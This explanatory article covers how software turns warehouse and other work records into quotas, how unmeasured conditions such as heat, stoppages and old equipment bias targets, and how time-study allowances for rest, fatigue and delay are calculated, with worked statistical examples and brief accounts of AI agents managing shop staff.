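# How AI systems that set work targets for people should allow for conditions they do not measure

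## How software turns work records into a quota

A work target is an amount of work, or a time per task, that an employer expects a person to achieve, such as 200 items an hour for a warehouse picker or half an hour for a courier to deliver a meal. A target is a quota if missing it brings a consequence, such as a warning, lost pay or dismissal. Factories had quotas long before they had computers, but scanners, phones and login systems now record almost every step of many jobs, and employers use software to turn those records into targets, measure each person against them and identify those who fall short.

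The use of software to assign, measure or evaluate work, or to discipline workers, is usually called algorithmic management. Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts*, a paper for the European Commission's research service, trace it back to scientific management, the movement that brought stopwatches into factories around 1900. They borrow five management functions from the French engineer Henri Fayol (planning, staffing, commanding, coordinating and controlling) and argue that software can take over part of each one if someone can put the problem into numbers.

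That proviso causes most of the trouble with targets. Records of past work contain a lot about output and time but very little about circumstances. A picker who handled 150 items in an hour may have been slow, or she may have stood beside a stopped conveyor for twenty minutes and worked at 225 items an hour while it ran. An omitted condition is anything that changes how much a person can do but is not an input to the model that sets the target. Whether a condition is omitted therefore depends on the model, which can be as simple as an average. Temperature, for example, is an omitted condition only if the system does not take it into account.

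### One quota, from scan to warning

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) examines Amazon's fulfilment centres, the warehouses where staff shelve, pick and pack online orders. Between September 2020 and June 2022, Cheon followed three online communities run by the workers, and she interviewed 16 workers, none of them managers, from 16 centres in 12 US states. She had no access to the buildings, and many workers refused to talk, most of them mentioning a non-disclosure agreement or a lack of energy. The study therefore describes the system as workers saw it a few years ago. Amazon's account could differ, and the rates may well have changed since.

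It takes five steps to get from a record to a consequence.

1. The worker leaves records. She scans her badge to log in and then scans each item, shelf and container she handles, and every scan carries a time, a place and a name. In other jobs the records come from a courier's GPS position or from an office worker's logins.
2. A rule or a model turns a pile of past records into one figure. The figure could be the average of what people managed, or a percentile, such as the hourly output that a quarter of past shifts fell short of, or a prediction for this particular task. The workers' accounts do not reveal which of these Amazon uses.
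3. The employer adopts that figure as the target. Workers in the online communities put it at more than 200 picks an hour for a new hire and 420 in peak season. At 200 an hour a picker has 18 seconds for each item. At 420 she has under nine.
4. Software compares each worker's output with the target. A screen at the workstation displays the worker's units per hour so far, and managers can follow everyone's figures on a laptop. The software also times the gap between one scan and the next, which workers call "scan to scan". One of them put the limit for half-building a box at five seconds.
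5. A shortfall has a consequence. Workers who do not "make rate" risk discipline, up to and including dismissal. Long gaps between scans count separately, as "time off task": after three to five minutes a worker may have to account for the gap to a manager, and one interviewee said that more than two hours of it meant "instant termination".

The fourth step allowed little slack. One picker recalled that meeting 99.6% of the target rate counted as underperformance unless his manager accepted an excuse. At a target of 200 picks an hour, that is less than one item short per hour.

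### What the scans miss

Amazon's staff distinguish "direct" work, meaning receiving, stowing, picking and packing, from "indirect" work, such as restocking stations, clearing away empty containers and training new colleagues. Only direct work produces a steady stream of scans. One interviewee, who trained others, said that the computer showed him as "doing nothing", so he had to enter a labour code by hand to explain the gap in his record.

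Scan records can also be misleading about the work they cover. When a conveyor line stops, the packers downstream have nothing to process while the clock keeps running, and one worker told Cheon that the stoppage appeared in her record as missed deadlines. Scanners log people out in the middle of a task. Break time counts towards the rate too, at least at one interviewee's centre, so a worker has to make up the fifteen minutes. A worker with a target of 200 picks an hour must make 2,000 in a ten-hour shift, and two such breaks leave her nine and a half hours to do it, which raises the rate to about 210 an hour. Another worker complained that the metrics made no adjustment for switching between tasks, emergencies or extreme weather, and a third that bulky, awkward goods earned no more credit than easy ones.

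Amazon's managers could put some of this right. Cheon and Erickson call them "context probers" because they could ask what had happened during a gap and clear it from the record, but they did not always do so. One worker found that managers sometimes believed his explanation and sometimes gave him a verbal warning for a delay he had not caused. Another, whom the system had wrongly recorded as being on break for an hour, got the entry corrected and credited her decent relationship with management. A correction that depends on being liked is better than none, but it is a weak safeguard for somebody who has just started or has fallen out with the shift manager.

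Records can also overstate output. Some workers raised their recorded pace by scanning one book and its shelf ten times, then shelving ten identical copies in a single pile. Others printed the barcodes and scanned them all at a cart, without walking to the shelves between scans. Friends scanned items for each other to cover trips away from the station. One interviewee said some managers edited the hours in the system to improve their own figures. A target computed from such records is therefore based on output figures that are too low in some places and too high in others, and the records don't show which are which.

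Nothing suggests this is unique to Amazon. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026), a study of platform work in India, reports that rigid targets in warehouses and "dark stores" (small warehouses that serve delivery apps) do not account for weather, flooding or heat. Platform workers also described penalties for things outside their control, such as traffic, and a penalty could wipe out a week's income. The two researchers interviewed 16 workers and 21 other people with a stake in the industry. These interviews are enough to establish that such penalties occur, but there are far too few of them to tell how common the penalties are.

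### Four kinds of omitted condition

Heatwaves, awkward aisles, bad knees and unlucky orders can all lower a worker's measured output, but they leave different patterns in the data. Two useful questions about a condition are how many people it affects and how long it lasts.

A common shock affects many workers at once and then passes. Examples are the stopped conveyor, a hot afternoon and a flooded road. Because everyone's output drops together, this is the easiest kind of condition to spot afterward, even if nobody measured the cause.

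Some conditions are tied to a particular place or machine. An interviewee who had helped Amazon's managers with their data said he could see in the records that picking from a certain aisle was 10% slower, whoever was picking. His account does not establish whether the rate allowed for this. If it did not, the target left out a condition that the company already had data on.

Differences between people, such as experience, height, age, pregnancy, disability and old injuries, remain when they move from aisle to aisle. An employer may have no right to record some of these, so collecting better data will not always solve the problem.

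The remaining variation comes from chance. The software may send a picker on a route with its items close together or scattered across the building. One hour's orders may be mostly chocolate bars and the next hour's mostly popcorn machines. Because these conditions can change from day to day, good and bad luck roughly cancel over enough shifts, but they may not over a single shift.

Put together, in a simplified form:

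recorded output = output the model expects + common shock + place or equipment + person + chance

A hypothetical picker has a target of 200 picks an hour and records 170. The heat may have reduced her count by 15, a worn-out scanner by 10 and inexperience in her first week by another 10, while an easy run of orders added 5. Software that has only her scans and the target cannot distinguish this hour from one in which she took it easy. In practice, these effects do not simply add up, since heat presumably slows a tired person more than a fresh one.

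The boundaries are not always clear, either. A scanner losing its connection is chance if it happens once, but a lasting difference in equipment if it happens every day. Fatigue is harder to classify. Most people slow down late in a long shift, so fatigue is partly common, but how much they slow depends on their health and earlier work. One worker who had helped run picking admitted that on busy days she sometimes left a person picking for ten hours without a change of task.

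An employer can often tell whether the worker or the conditions caused a slowdown by moving people around. If several pickers take turns in the slow aisle and all of them lose about 10%, the aisle is the cause. If one man always works there and nobody else does, his records cannot show whether he or the aisle is slow. *Infios adds AI tools to warehouse management software* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a tool that searches a warehouse's data for blocked orders and misplaced stock and suggests a cause. Infios sells it to speed up repairs, but the same data could also explain a picker's bad hour.

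### Rules, models and agents

Omitted conditions get into a target by different routes, depending on what sets the number.

With a fixed rule, a person chooses a figure or formula and the software applies it. Industrial engineers traditionally time the job and then add an allowance for rest and delay. The quota accounts only for what the person thought to include, and it stays the same in a heatwave unless somebody changes it. But a fixed figure is easy to publish, and a worker who knows it can dispute it.

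A predictive model is a statistical program that learns from past records how long a task takes, given inputs such as the distance to the shelf or the weight of the item. A quota based on it can be lower when the walk is longer. If heat or breakdowns are missing from its inputs, the model cannot adjust for them, and their past effects are averaged into its predictions. Public evidence is thin, and a documented case of a predictive model setting a quota, with its inputs listed, is hard to find. The Amazon workers could report their rate but not how it was set, and Kumar and Narayanan call the Indian warehouse targets "rigid", which sounds more like a fixed rule than a model that responds to circumstances.

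The third possibility is a language-model agent, a program that receives a goal in plain words, along with tools such as email and a payment card, and works out the steps itself. One such agent has written rules for paid staff, although in 2022 Baiocco and colleagues held that algorithms could not set strategies and rules on their own, and that management without human intervention belonged to science fiction. In 2026 Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, put an agent named Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, in charge of a shop in San Francisco, with $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. Luna hired the staff after phone interviews. *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, lists staff schedules among the decisions that Luna mostly made without human input. Moneywise reported that Luna updated the staff handbook when the shop's camera showed an employee on a smartphone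 during a slow period.

In August 2026 Luna, an AI store manager, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The details in The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) make the agent look lax rather than harsh, and one shop worker described it to Pirate Wires as "a damn near non-entity". Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. For months it issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual step. Staff at Andon Labs had to prompt it to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

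Punctuality is not a work target, but the case follows the same five steps, and it stalled at the last two. Luna had enough information about the lateness to issue warnings, but it did not check the record against its own policy until people told it to. The case also supports part of the 2022 argument. The agent set rules but needed people for the awkward individual case, which is where Baiocco and colleagues expected human managers to remain. Luna's staff had more protection than most. Andon Labs employs them itself, on guaranteed pay, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. An ordinary employer might offer neither guaranteed pay nor human review, though some US states now legally restrict what a company may do to a warehouse worker who misses a quota.

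Andon Labs has a second agent, Mona, managing baristas at a café in Stockholm, and Lichtenberg reports that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. None of these accounts mentions an output quota, and no other case has come to light of an agent setting one for paid staff in 2025 or 2026. Mona's early record does suggest what might go wrong. Willison (2026) reports that in its first week of stocking the café, it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

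## How an omitted condition distorts a target

One hour of scans cannot show whether heat, a worn-out scanner or idleness held a picker back. Records from many people over many days can show some of it, and a little arithmetic establishes how much. The usual method splits each record into four parts:

output = average + worker effect + day effect + leftover noise

The average is what a typical worker produces on a typical day. A worker effect is how far one person's output is usually above or below that average. A day effect is how much everybody's output rises or falls together on a particular day, so it includes the effect of a common shock such as a heatwave. The leftover noise is everything else, including an awkward run of orders or a bad night's sleep.

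Names such as "worker effect" describe patterns in the records and can mislead about causes, because a worker effect also includes the effect of any faulty equipment that the same person always uses.

In a hypothetical warehouse, pickers average 100 units an hour over a shift. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from an average, is 8 units between workers, 10 between days and 6 for the remaining unexplained variation. If each part follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of the workers have a usual rate between 92 and 108.

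When the parts are unrelated, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. The variance of a single shift is therefore 64 (workers) + 100 (days) + 36 (noise) = 200, and its standard deviation is √200, or about 14.1. Days account for half of the variance, workers for 32% and noise for 18%. If a manager compares one picker's Monday with another picker's Thursday, the difference will, on average, reflect the days more than the pickers.

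### Twenty workers, five days

Suppose the employer estimates the average to set a target by observing 20 workers on the same five days, for a total of 100 shifts. The standard error is the typical distance between an average estimated from a sample and the true average. If the 100 shifts were independent, the standard error would be the square root of the variance divided by 100, which is √(200/100), or about 1.4 units.

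But the employer has seen only five days, however many people worked on them. Each part of the variance has to be divided by the number of separate draws behind it, which means 20 workers, 5 days and 100 lots of noise:

64/20 + 100/5 + 36/100 = 3.2 + 20 + 0.36 = 23.56

The square root of that is 4.9, more than three times the first answer of 1.4, and nearly all of it comes from differences between days. The first answer would be right for 100 different workers, each observed on a different day.

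An error of 4.9 is enough to change how often workers miss their quota. Suppose the employer sets the quota at 90% of the measured average. In an ordinary week the measured average is 100 and the quota is 90. In a slightly lucky week they are 105 and 94.5, and in a slightly unlucky week they are 95 and 85.5. An average worker then misses the quota on about 11% of shifts if the study took place in the unlucky week and about 32% if it took place in the lucky one, even though nobody works any differently.

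Software makes it easy to collect more scans, but more scans from the same five days hardly help.

| Records | Shifts | Standard error if shifts were independent | Standard error counting shared days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 workers, 5 days | 100 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 200 workers, the same 5 days | 1,000 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 20 workers, 50 days | 1,000 | 0.45 | 2.3 |

Even with an unlimited number of workers, the error would still be √(100/5), or about 4.5, because they all worked the same five days. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of methods in economics, states that such shocks "do not wash out". Ten times as many days would reduce the error far more than ten times as many workers.

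Economists' standard measure of this error is the Moulton factor, the ratio of the true variance to the naive one. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give its simplest form as 1 + (M − 1)ρ, where M is the number of records in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two records from the same group. In the picker example, each day holds 20 records with a correlation of 0.5, so the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. Counting the repeated workers as well raises it to nearly 12. Even if two records from the same day had a correlation of only 0.01, the true variance in a warehouse with 1,000 pickers would be about 11 times the naive one.

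The small standard error, about 1.9, is correct for the 20 pickers' average over those five days, but the employer wants a target for other days. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) analyses a similar problem in a comparison between two groups, each with its own shared shock. An analyst who ignores the shocks gets a valid estimate of the effect under study plus the difference between the shocks. For example, if one warehouse tries out new trolleys in the same week that another's conveyor keeps failing, the scans can measure the gap between the two sites very precisely, but that gap includes the effect of the conveyor failures.

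A day effect is detectable even when its cause is unknown. If days differed only by noise, the average of the same 20 workers would vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 6/√20, or about 1.3 units. In the example, the standard deviation is about 10. Something is affecting all the workers at once, although five days are too few to measure the size of the effect well.

In *Volatility in School Test Scores*, Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger (2002) used similar reasoning to estimate how much of a school's score was luck, drawing on the test scores of nearly 300,000 children in North Carolina. Some of the luck came from which children happened to be in the year group, and they could calculate that part from the number of pupils. The rest came from one-off events, such as a flu season or a dog barking outside on the day of the test, which can affect a whole class whatever its size. Nobody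 had recorded these events, so they looked at how much of each change in scores lasted into later years and counted what faded as luck. They estimated that over 70% of the variance in a school's year-to-year changes was temporary. States were already attaching money to these scores, and California planned to spend $677 million on teacher incentives in 2001.

### Missing a quota of 90

Suppose the employer gets the average right and sets the quota at 90. An exactly average worker has a worker effect of zero, but her output still varies between shifts because of day effects and noise, with a standard deviation of √(100 + 36), or 11.7. The quota is 10 units below her average, which is 0.86 standard deviations. On a bell curve, she misses it on about one shift in five, and each miss could bring a warning she does not deserve.

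Employers often average over a week to be fairer. This works well if luck is independent from day to day. The variance of a five-day average is then 136/5, so the standard deviation falls to 5.2 and the worker misses the quota in about 3% of weeks.

But a heatwave or a broken conveyor can last all week, and then averaging reduces only the noise, not the day effect. The variance is 100 + 36/5 = 107.2, the standard deviation is 10.4, and she misses in about 17% of weeks, so averaging barely helps her. An employer who assumes independent days will think an average worker misses only one week in 36, and will therefore treat a miss as good evidence of slacking, when an average worker misses about one week in six.

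Shared conditions also cause misses to cluster on the same days. Workers in the example differ from each other on a given day with a standard deviation of 10 (√(64 + 36)). On an ordinary day, about 16% of the staff fall short of 90. On a day that lowers everyone's output by 10 units, half do, and on a day that raises it by 10, only about 2% do. A manager who reviews the misses one at a time will not notice this pattern, but grouping them by date will reveal it.

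### How large these effects are in real records

The picker numbers are invented, and real workplaces differ a lot. For long-distance truck drivers, mileage varies greatly from week to week. *Worker overconfidence* (Hoffman and Burks, 2020) followed 895 newly trained drivers at an American haulage firm who were mostly paid by the mile. In its baseline model, estimated on 699 of them, drivers averaged about 2,000 miles a week, with a standard deviation of 292 miles between drivers and 708 from one week to the next. Managers blamed the weekly swings on weather, traffic, loading times and bad assignments of loads. The 708 miles also include weeks when a driver simply drove less, and the model does not separate conditions shared by many drivers from one driver's luck.

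On those figures, the driver accounts for only about 15% of the variance in one week's miles, so a firm that judges a driver on one week is judging mostly other factors. If a driver falls 500 miles short of the average in a week, the best guess is a long-run shortfall of about 73 miles a week. After 20 weeks of records, the sensible weight on the driver's own results rises to 77%.

Shared conditions may matter less in indoor warehouse work. *It does not matter how hard you work* (Sheveleva, Jones and Harris, 2023) analysed 2.6 million records from a British retailer's warehouse, where 540 people moved goods from delivery containers into storage. It modelled the logarithm of output per second as the sum of a worker effect, a task effect and an effect for each hour of each date. The standard deviations were about 0.22 for workers and 0.07 for time, or very roughly 22% and 7%, so shared conditions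 had a much smaller effect than differences between people, the reverse of the picker example. The task had the largest effect, at 0.57. On its own, the product being handled explained 52% of the variation, compared with 12% for the worker and 5% for the time.

This gives some reassurance about common shocks, but the time effect would probably not capture a stoppage between two tasks, because the clock ran only while people were moving goods. The data also come from just one warehouse over 230 days.

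How long bad conditions last also matters, as the difference between 3% and 17% shows. *Inter-dependent, heterogeneous, and time-varying service-time distributions in call centers* (Ibrahim, L'Ecuyer and colleagues, 2015) analyses a year of calls at Hydro-Québec, a Canadian electricity company. Its model includes a weekly effect for each agent, part of which can carry over into the following week. The carry-over was statistically significant in 246 of 550 combinations of agent and call type. In one reported case it was about 0.7, so if the agent was 50 seconds slower per call than usual in one week, the model's forecast was 35 seconds slower after one week and about 12 seconds slower after four. The researchers suggest stress, fatigue and loss of motivation as possible reasons. These effects were specific to individual agents rather than shared by everybody, but they too make an agent who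 misses a weekly quota more likely to miss the next one.

### How a condition goes missing

An omitted condition distorts a target most simply when nobody records it, because its effect is then averaged over every record. Suppose a warehouse works 250 days a year, and on 30 of them heat lowers output by 15 units an hour. The yearly average falls by only 1.8 units. A target equal to that average is 1.8 units too easy on most days and 13.2 too hard on the 30 hot ones. The target is correct on average over the year, but a worker can still receive a warning for missing it on a hot day. Task difficulty often goes unrecorded too. Sheveleva and colleagues point out that even research using a firm's own detailed records typically has no information on who got which task.

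Cleaning the data can also remove a condition. An analyst who wants to know how fast people pick will naturally exclude the time when the conveyor was down. If pickers average 100 units an hour while it runs, and it stops for half an hour in each eight-hour shift, they finish with 750 units. A target of 100 units for every hour on the clock requires 800. The average worker falls about 6% short every day, and the stoppage that explains the shortfall is missing from the data used to set the target.

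At the British warehouse, recorded working time left out breaks and other duties. Dividing the study's averages gives about 1,575 units per hour of recorded working time, but workers moved only about 665 units per calendar hour. Part of the gap is time people spent temporarily on another job, and nothing suggests that the retailer confused the two figures. An employer who did confuse them would set a quota more than twice what people achieve. Call centre planners also have to choose what to leave out. Koole, Li and Ding (2024), in *Call center data analysis and model validation*, compared simulations with a centre's actual waiting times and concluded that a precise model has to explicitly include breaks and the differences between agents.

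Recording a condition does not help a model predict its effect if the condition never varies. A predictive model learns the effect of heat by comparing hot hours with cool ones. If a warehouse installs thermometers in October and trains its model on the winter's records, every reading is between, say, 16 and 19 degrees, and the model cannot learn how 33 degrees affects the work. Although temperature is an input, the model's predictions in the first heatwave will be unreliable. The same applies to a conveyor speed or staffing level that has not changed since the records began.

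Finally, if the employer moves the shelves, buys different scanners, or adds a duty after the records are made, the target still reflects the old conditions. One of Hydro-Québec's agents started taking a fourth type of call on day 208 of the year, and from then on the agent's average call length rose for two of the types the agent already handled. The extra duty seems to have slowed this agent. But when Ibrahim and colleagues added the number of call types to their models, the predictions for agents in general got worse, so one agent's record is weak grounds for adjusting everyone's target.

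### Workers who have already left

Work records also leave out people who found the pace too hard, because they have often quit or lost their jobs. A target computed from current staff is therefore an average of the people who could stand the pace, which is a form of survivorship bias.

Epidemiologists call this problem the healthy worker effect. *Quantification of the healthy worker effect* reports that electricians in active employment in Denmark had a death rate 40% lower than the general population, while those who had left the workforce had a higher rate than the general population. The work itself is unlikely to explain the lower rate, because people in poor health drop out or never start. *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* describes a similar effect, in which the workers least susceptible to an exposure stay longest. The study included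 only people who had already worked for three years, so it missed those who left sooner.

These studies measure deaths and give no direct evidence about output, but data on truckers do. Hoffman and Burks found that drivers who had averaged 100 more miles a week so far were about 8% less likely to quit in any given week. Annual staff turnover at large firms in that part of the industry often exceeds 100%, so this selection happens quickly. Some of the drivers who left may have had low mileage because of a run of bad loads, in which case the remaining drivers' records understate how common bad loads are.

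In the picker example, suppose that the slowest quarter of workers leave and the employer calculates the average from those who remain. The average is then 103.4 instead of 100, so a quota set at 90% of it rises from 90 to 93. A newcomer of average ability now misses the quota on about 28% of shifts instead of 20%.

### When old scanners look like low effort

So far the omitted condition has mostly struck at random. It does a different kind of harm when it falls more on some workers than on others, because software then attributes the condition to the workers. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and the formula is standard. Suppose that output really depends on two things:

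output = a + b × shift + c × scanner + noise

Here "shift" is 1 for the night shift and 0 for the day shift, "scanner" is 1 for an old scanner and 0 for a new one, b is the true difference between the shifts, and c is the effect of an old scanner. If the analyst leaves the scanner out and compares the shifts, the estimate does not settle at b. It settles at

b + c × d

where d is the covariance of shift and scanner divided by the variance of shift. With two groups this is simply the share of the night shift that has old scanners minus the share of the day shift that does.

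Suppose workers process 100 units an hour with a newer scanner and 10 fewer with an old one, so c = −10. On the night shift 80% of people have an old scanner, and on the day shift 20% do, so d = 0.6. The two shifts work equally hard, so b = 0. The day shift averages 100 − 10 × 0.2 = 98 units an hour and the night shift 100 − 10 × 0.8 = 92. The measured difference is −6, and a manager who has only the output figures will conclude that the night shift is slacking. Even if the night shift were truly 2 units an hour faster, it would appear 4 units slower.

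The formula does not include the number of records. Five more years of scans would make the estimate of −6 more precise but would not move it closer to zero, whereas an error from shared days shrinks as the days accumulate.

The bias disappears if c or d is zero. If each shift had the same share of old scanners, the comparison between shifts would be fair, though the people using the old ones would still look slow. The bias can also favor people, so a night shift with emptier aisles would look more diligent than it is.

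Recording which scanner each person uses mostly solves the problem here, because both shifts have old and new scanners and the software can compare people using the same kind. If the night shift had all the old scanners and the day shift all the new ones, recording them would not help until the employer swapped some between shifts.

Task difficulty could cause the same error in the British warehouse, where it has a stronger effect than the scanners in the example. The average worker was 4.6 times as productive on easy products (10th percentile of difficulty) as on hard ones (90th percentile). On products of average difficulty, the corresponding gap between fast and slow workers was only 1.9-fold. Yet the output threshold for bonus pay was the same for every product. The company meant to assign products at random, and the average worker handled about 1,080 different ones, so luck should largely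 have evened out. But managers told the researchers they were concerned that employees tried to influence which goods the delivery-truck drivers brought them, and the effects of that would not even out.

An Amazon picker told Cheon and Erickson that people who got a route with its items too spread out would log out of the scanner and wait five minutes. The system would give the route to somebody else, and when they logged back in they would probably get a better one. This raises the rate of the picker who logs out and lowers the rate of the one who gets the bad route. Unless the target allows for the route, the first picker will look like a better worker than the second.

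## How engineers add time for rest, fatigue and delay

Engineers were adding time for awkward work and broken equipment long before workers carried scanners. Provost (1959), in *A Statistical Evaluation of Three Methods Used in Sampling Memomotion Film*, dates the practice to Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who led the scientific management movement. Taylor began timing factory jobs in 1881, and by 1883 he was running long studies to find out how much extra time workers needed for interruptions. Engineering courses still teach the resulting method, called time study.

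### From the stopwatch to the standard

Suppose an engineer times a packer as she fills and seals a series of boxes. Her average time, say 30 seconds a box, is the observed time.

The packer may be unusually fast, or she may have slowed down because someone is holding a stopwatch. The engineer therefore compares her pace with that of a qualified worker making an ordinary effort and expresses the comparison as a percentage, the performance rating. A rating of 120% means that she was working 20% faster than normal. The observed time multiplied by the rating is the normal time, which is how long a qualified worker would need at an ordinary pace:

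normal time = observed time × rating = 30 × 1.20 = 36 seconds

This works only if engineers agree on what an ordinary pace is. *Introduction to Work Measurement*, a set of lecture slides from King Saud University, gives walking at three miles an hour on level ground as a benchmark. An average worker must also be able to keep up the pace for a whole shift, day after day, without harming her health.

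At 36 seconds a box the packer would fill 100 boxes an hour, but only if she never stopped. She has to drink, rest and wait for cardboard, so the engineer adds an allowance. With an allowance of 15%:

standard time = normal time × (1 + allowance) = 36 × 1.15 = 41.4 seconds

That makes 87 boxes an hour. A quota based only on the stopwatch time would be 120, so the two adjustments together lower it by more than a quarter.

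Both adjustments depend on judgement. Rating the packer at 110% instead of 120% would have raised the standard from 87 to 95 boxes an hour. *Allowances*, a textbook chapter, recommends training raters and having them rate each part of the job at least twice. It describes allowances for personal needs and delay as straightforward, but those for fatigue as often problematic.

According to the King Saud slides, companies want most workers to reach the standard fairly easily, so they typically set it at a level that an average worker could beat by 30%. That margin can hide an allowance that is too small for a slow aisle or a hot afternoon. In the warehouse example with a quota at 90% of average output, an average picker beats the quota by only 11%. An employer who replaces an old time standard with a percentage of recent output may therefore remove much more slack than the allowance contained.

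An allowance should be added only to figures that leave out rest and delay, such as the British warehouse's recorded working time. Output per hour on the clock already reflects both, so adding an allowance would count them twice.

### What goes into an allowance

Engineers usually combine time for personal needs, fatigue and delay into one PFD allowance. Personal time, for needs such as toilet breaks and drinks of water, is typically 5%, or 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift. It normally excludes scheduled lunch breaks, but firms differ on whether it includes coffee breaks.

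Fatigue time compensates for the strain of the particular job. The King Saud slides give 5% for light or medium work and 20% or more for heavy work. Delay time covers breakdowns, late parts and waiting for instructions, all of which the slides treat as management's responsibility.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published tables for the fatigue component, and textbooks commonly credit it with the short list below as well. *Seminar exercises*, a set of slides from the University of Debrecen in Hungary, gives these percentages:

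| Component | Added to normal time |
|---|---|
| Personal needs (constant) | 5% |
| Basic fatigue (constant) | 4% |
| Standing | 2% |
| Abnormal position | 0–7% |
| Use of force | 0–22% |
| Bad light | 0–5% |
| Heat and humidity | 0–10% |
| Close attention | 0–5% |
| Noise | 0–5% |
| Mental strain | 1–8% |
| Monotony | 0–4% |
| Tediousness | 0–5% |

Every worker gets the two constant allowances, and the engineer chooses the rest to fit the job. The packer might get 9% for the constants, 2% for standing, 3% for lifting and the minimum 1% for mental strain, a total of 15%. If the engineer also gave her the full 10% for heat, the standard time would be 36 × 1.25 = 45 seconds and the target would fall from 87 boxes an hour to 80.

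The list has no entry for delay because delay depends on the building and its equipment, so the engineer has to measure it on site.

### Where the percentages come from

The ILO published a longer version, with points for each kind of strain, in its manual *Introduction to Work Study*. *Time Standards*, a handbook chapter, reproduces the points tables from the manual's 1992 edition and reports that a British consulting firm supplied them. It mentions no experiments behind the points. It also states that the usual 5% allowance for personal needs has no scientific or engineering basis.

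The chapter mainly criticizes the range of allowances as too narrow. A job with no points for strain still gets a 10% allowance, half of which is personal time, and a job with 30 points gets 15%. For the packer, 30 points of strain would lower the target from 91 boxes an hour to 87. If heavy work needs 20% or more, as the King Saud slides suggest, the choice of table can affect the target more than anything the engineer observes about the job.

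Some of the entries do not measure lost time. According to the chapter, it is doubtful that monotony slows people down, and employers should compensate for it with a higher wage. That seems right for a target, which should reflect what people can do rather than how unpleasant the work is, but only if monotony has no effect on speed.

Heat is a bigger problem for the tables, because the engineer is supposed to use the average temperature. This averages out the hot weeks, as does setting a target from a year's output. An allowance based on each day's temperature would avoid this.

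The tables also do not specify the length of the working day. The handbook chapter assumes eight hours a day, five days a week. For longer shifts, it recommends changing the level of output at which discipline begins, not the percentage. The ILO Encyclopaedia treats the whole working day as the most important period for calculating recovery time, and starts from how each source of strain changes over the day. Under that approach, a worker could need more rest in the tenth hour of a shift than in the second, whereas a percentage added to the time for every box gives the packer 5.4 extra seconds per box at any hour.

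Nobody can rest in 5.4 seconds, so to use the allowance, the packer has to work at the full pace of 100 boxes an hour until she has saved nearly eight minutes for a drink or a rest. At Amazon, a worker might have to explain a gap that long to a manager. An employer who enforces a rule like that could include a generous allowance in the target and still make it hard for people to take.

Engineers knew about these weaknesses. Provost quotes one who wrote that time study "reaches its lowest ebb in the matter of allowances", and another who warned against using allowances as a "dumping ground". Firms set allowances by experience, tradition or bargaining, partly because proper studies were expensive, and arbitrators have since had to rule on carelessly set ones. A target that includes these percentages is better than one with no allowance, but the evidence for the percentages is too weak to justify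 dismissing someone who falls 3% short.

### When a machine does part of the work

Engineers usually give no fatigue allowance for the part of a job that a machine does alone. Suppose a worker takes 20 seconds to load and unload a machine that then runs for 40 seconds. She can rest, drink coffee or talk to a supervisor during those 40 seconds, and her tiredness does not change the machine's speed.

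If a 60-second cycle includes 20 seconds of manual work, a 15% allowance on the manual part gives a standard time of 20 × 1.15 + 40 = 63 seconds, or 57 pieces an hour. Applying the 15% to the whole cycle gives 69 seconds, or 52 pieces an hour.

Some firms do add time to the machine's part, but for a different reason. On piece rates or bonus pay, a worker who spends two-thirds of her day waiting for a machine has little chance to earn more by working faster. The King Saud slides call the extra time a machine allowance and give this formula:

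standard time = manual time × (1 + PFD allowance) + machine time × (1 + machine allowance)

The employer can set the machine allowance to zero or make it equal to the PFD allowance.

Leaving out the fatigue allowance is fair only if the worker can rest while the machine runs. If she has to tend a second machine or carry boxes during those 40 seconds, she is working and needs the allowance. Software that assigns a new task whenever a worker is idle could therefore make an old standard too tight, even if every task takes as long as before.

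### Two meanings of 15%

An instruction to allow 15% is ambiguous. It can mean 15% of the time spent working, and then the engineer multiplies normal time by 1.15. It can also mean 15% of the whole shift. In that case people work for only 85% of the shift, and the engineer has to divide normal time by 0.85, which is the same as multiplying it by about 1.1765. The handbook chapter gives both formulas and leaves the choice to the firm:

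- share of working time: standard time = normal time × (1 + allowance)
- share of the shift: standard time = normal time ÷ (1 − allowance)

The gap between them is tiny for a small allowance but grows quickly.

| Allowance | Factor, as a share of working time | Minutes left per hour | Factor, as a share of the shift | Minutes left per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 2.9 | 1.053 | 3 |
| 15% | 1.15 | 7.8 | 1.176 | 9 |
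| 30% | 1.30 | 13.8 | 1.429 | 18 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 20 | 2.00 | 30 |

Allowances affect some workers' pay under Section 14(c) of the Fair Labor Standards Act, the US federal wage law. It lets employers with a special certificate pay less than the minimum wage to workers whose disabilities limit their output. An employer who pays by the piece must first time experienced workers without such disabilities. The regulation requires the employer to allow time for personal needs, fatigue and unavoidable delay, generally at least 15% (9 to 10 minutes an hour).

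The US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #39D* (2008) works through an example in which the timed workers average 40 units in 25 minutes, or 37.5 seconds each. If the local wage for the job is $8 an hour, the calculation goes as follows:

1. With a factor of 1.15, the standard time is 43.1 seconds, so the standard is about 83.5 units an hour. Making them takes 52.2 minutes of work and leaves only 7.8 minutes for everything else. The piece rate is about 9.6 cents.
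2. With a factor of 1.1765, the standard time is 44.1 seconds and the standard is 81.6 units. Making them takes 51 minutes, which leaves 9, and the piece rate is about 9.8 cents.
3. With a factor of 1.20, the standard time is 45 seconds and the standard is 80 units, which leaves 10 minutes. The piece rate is 10 cents.

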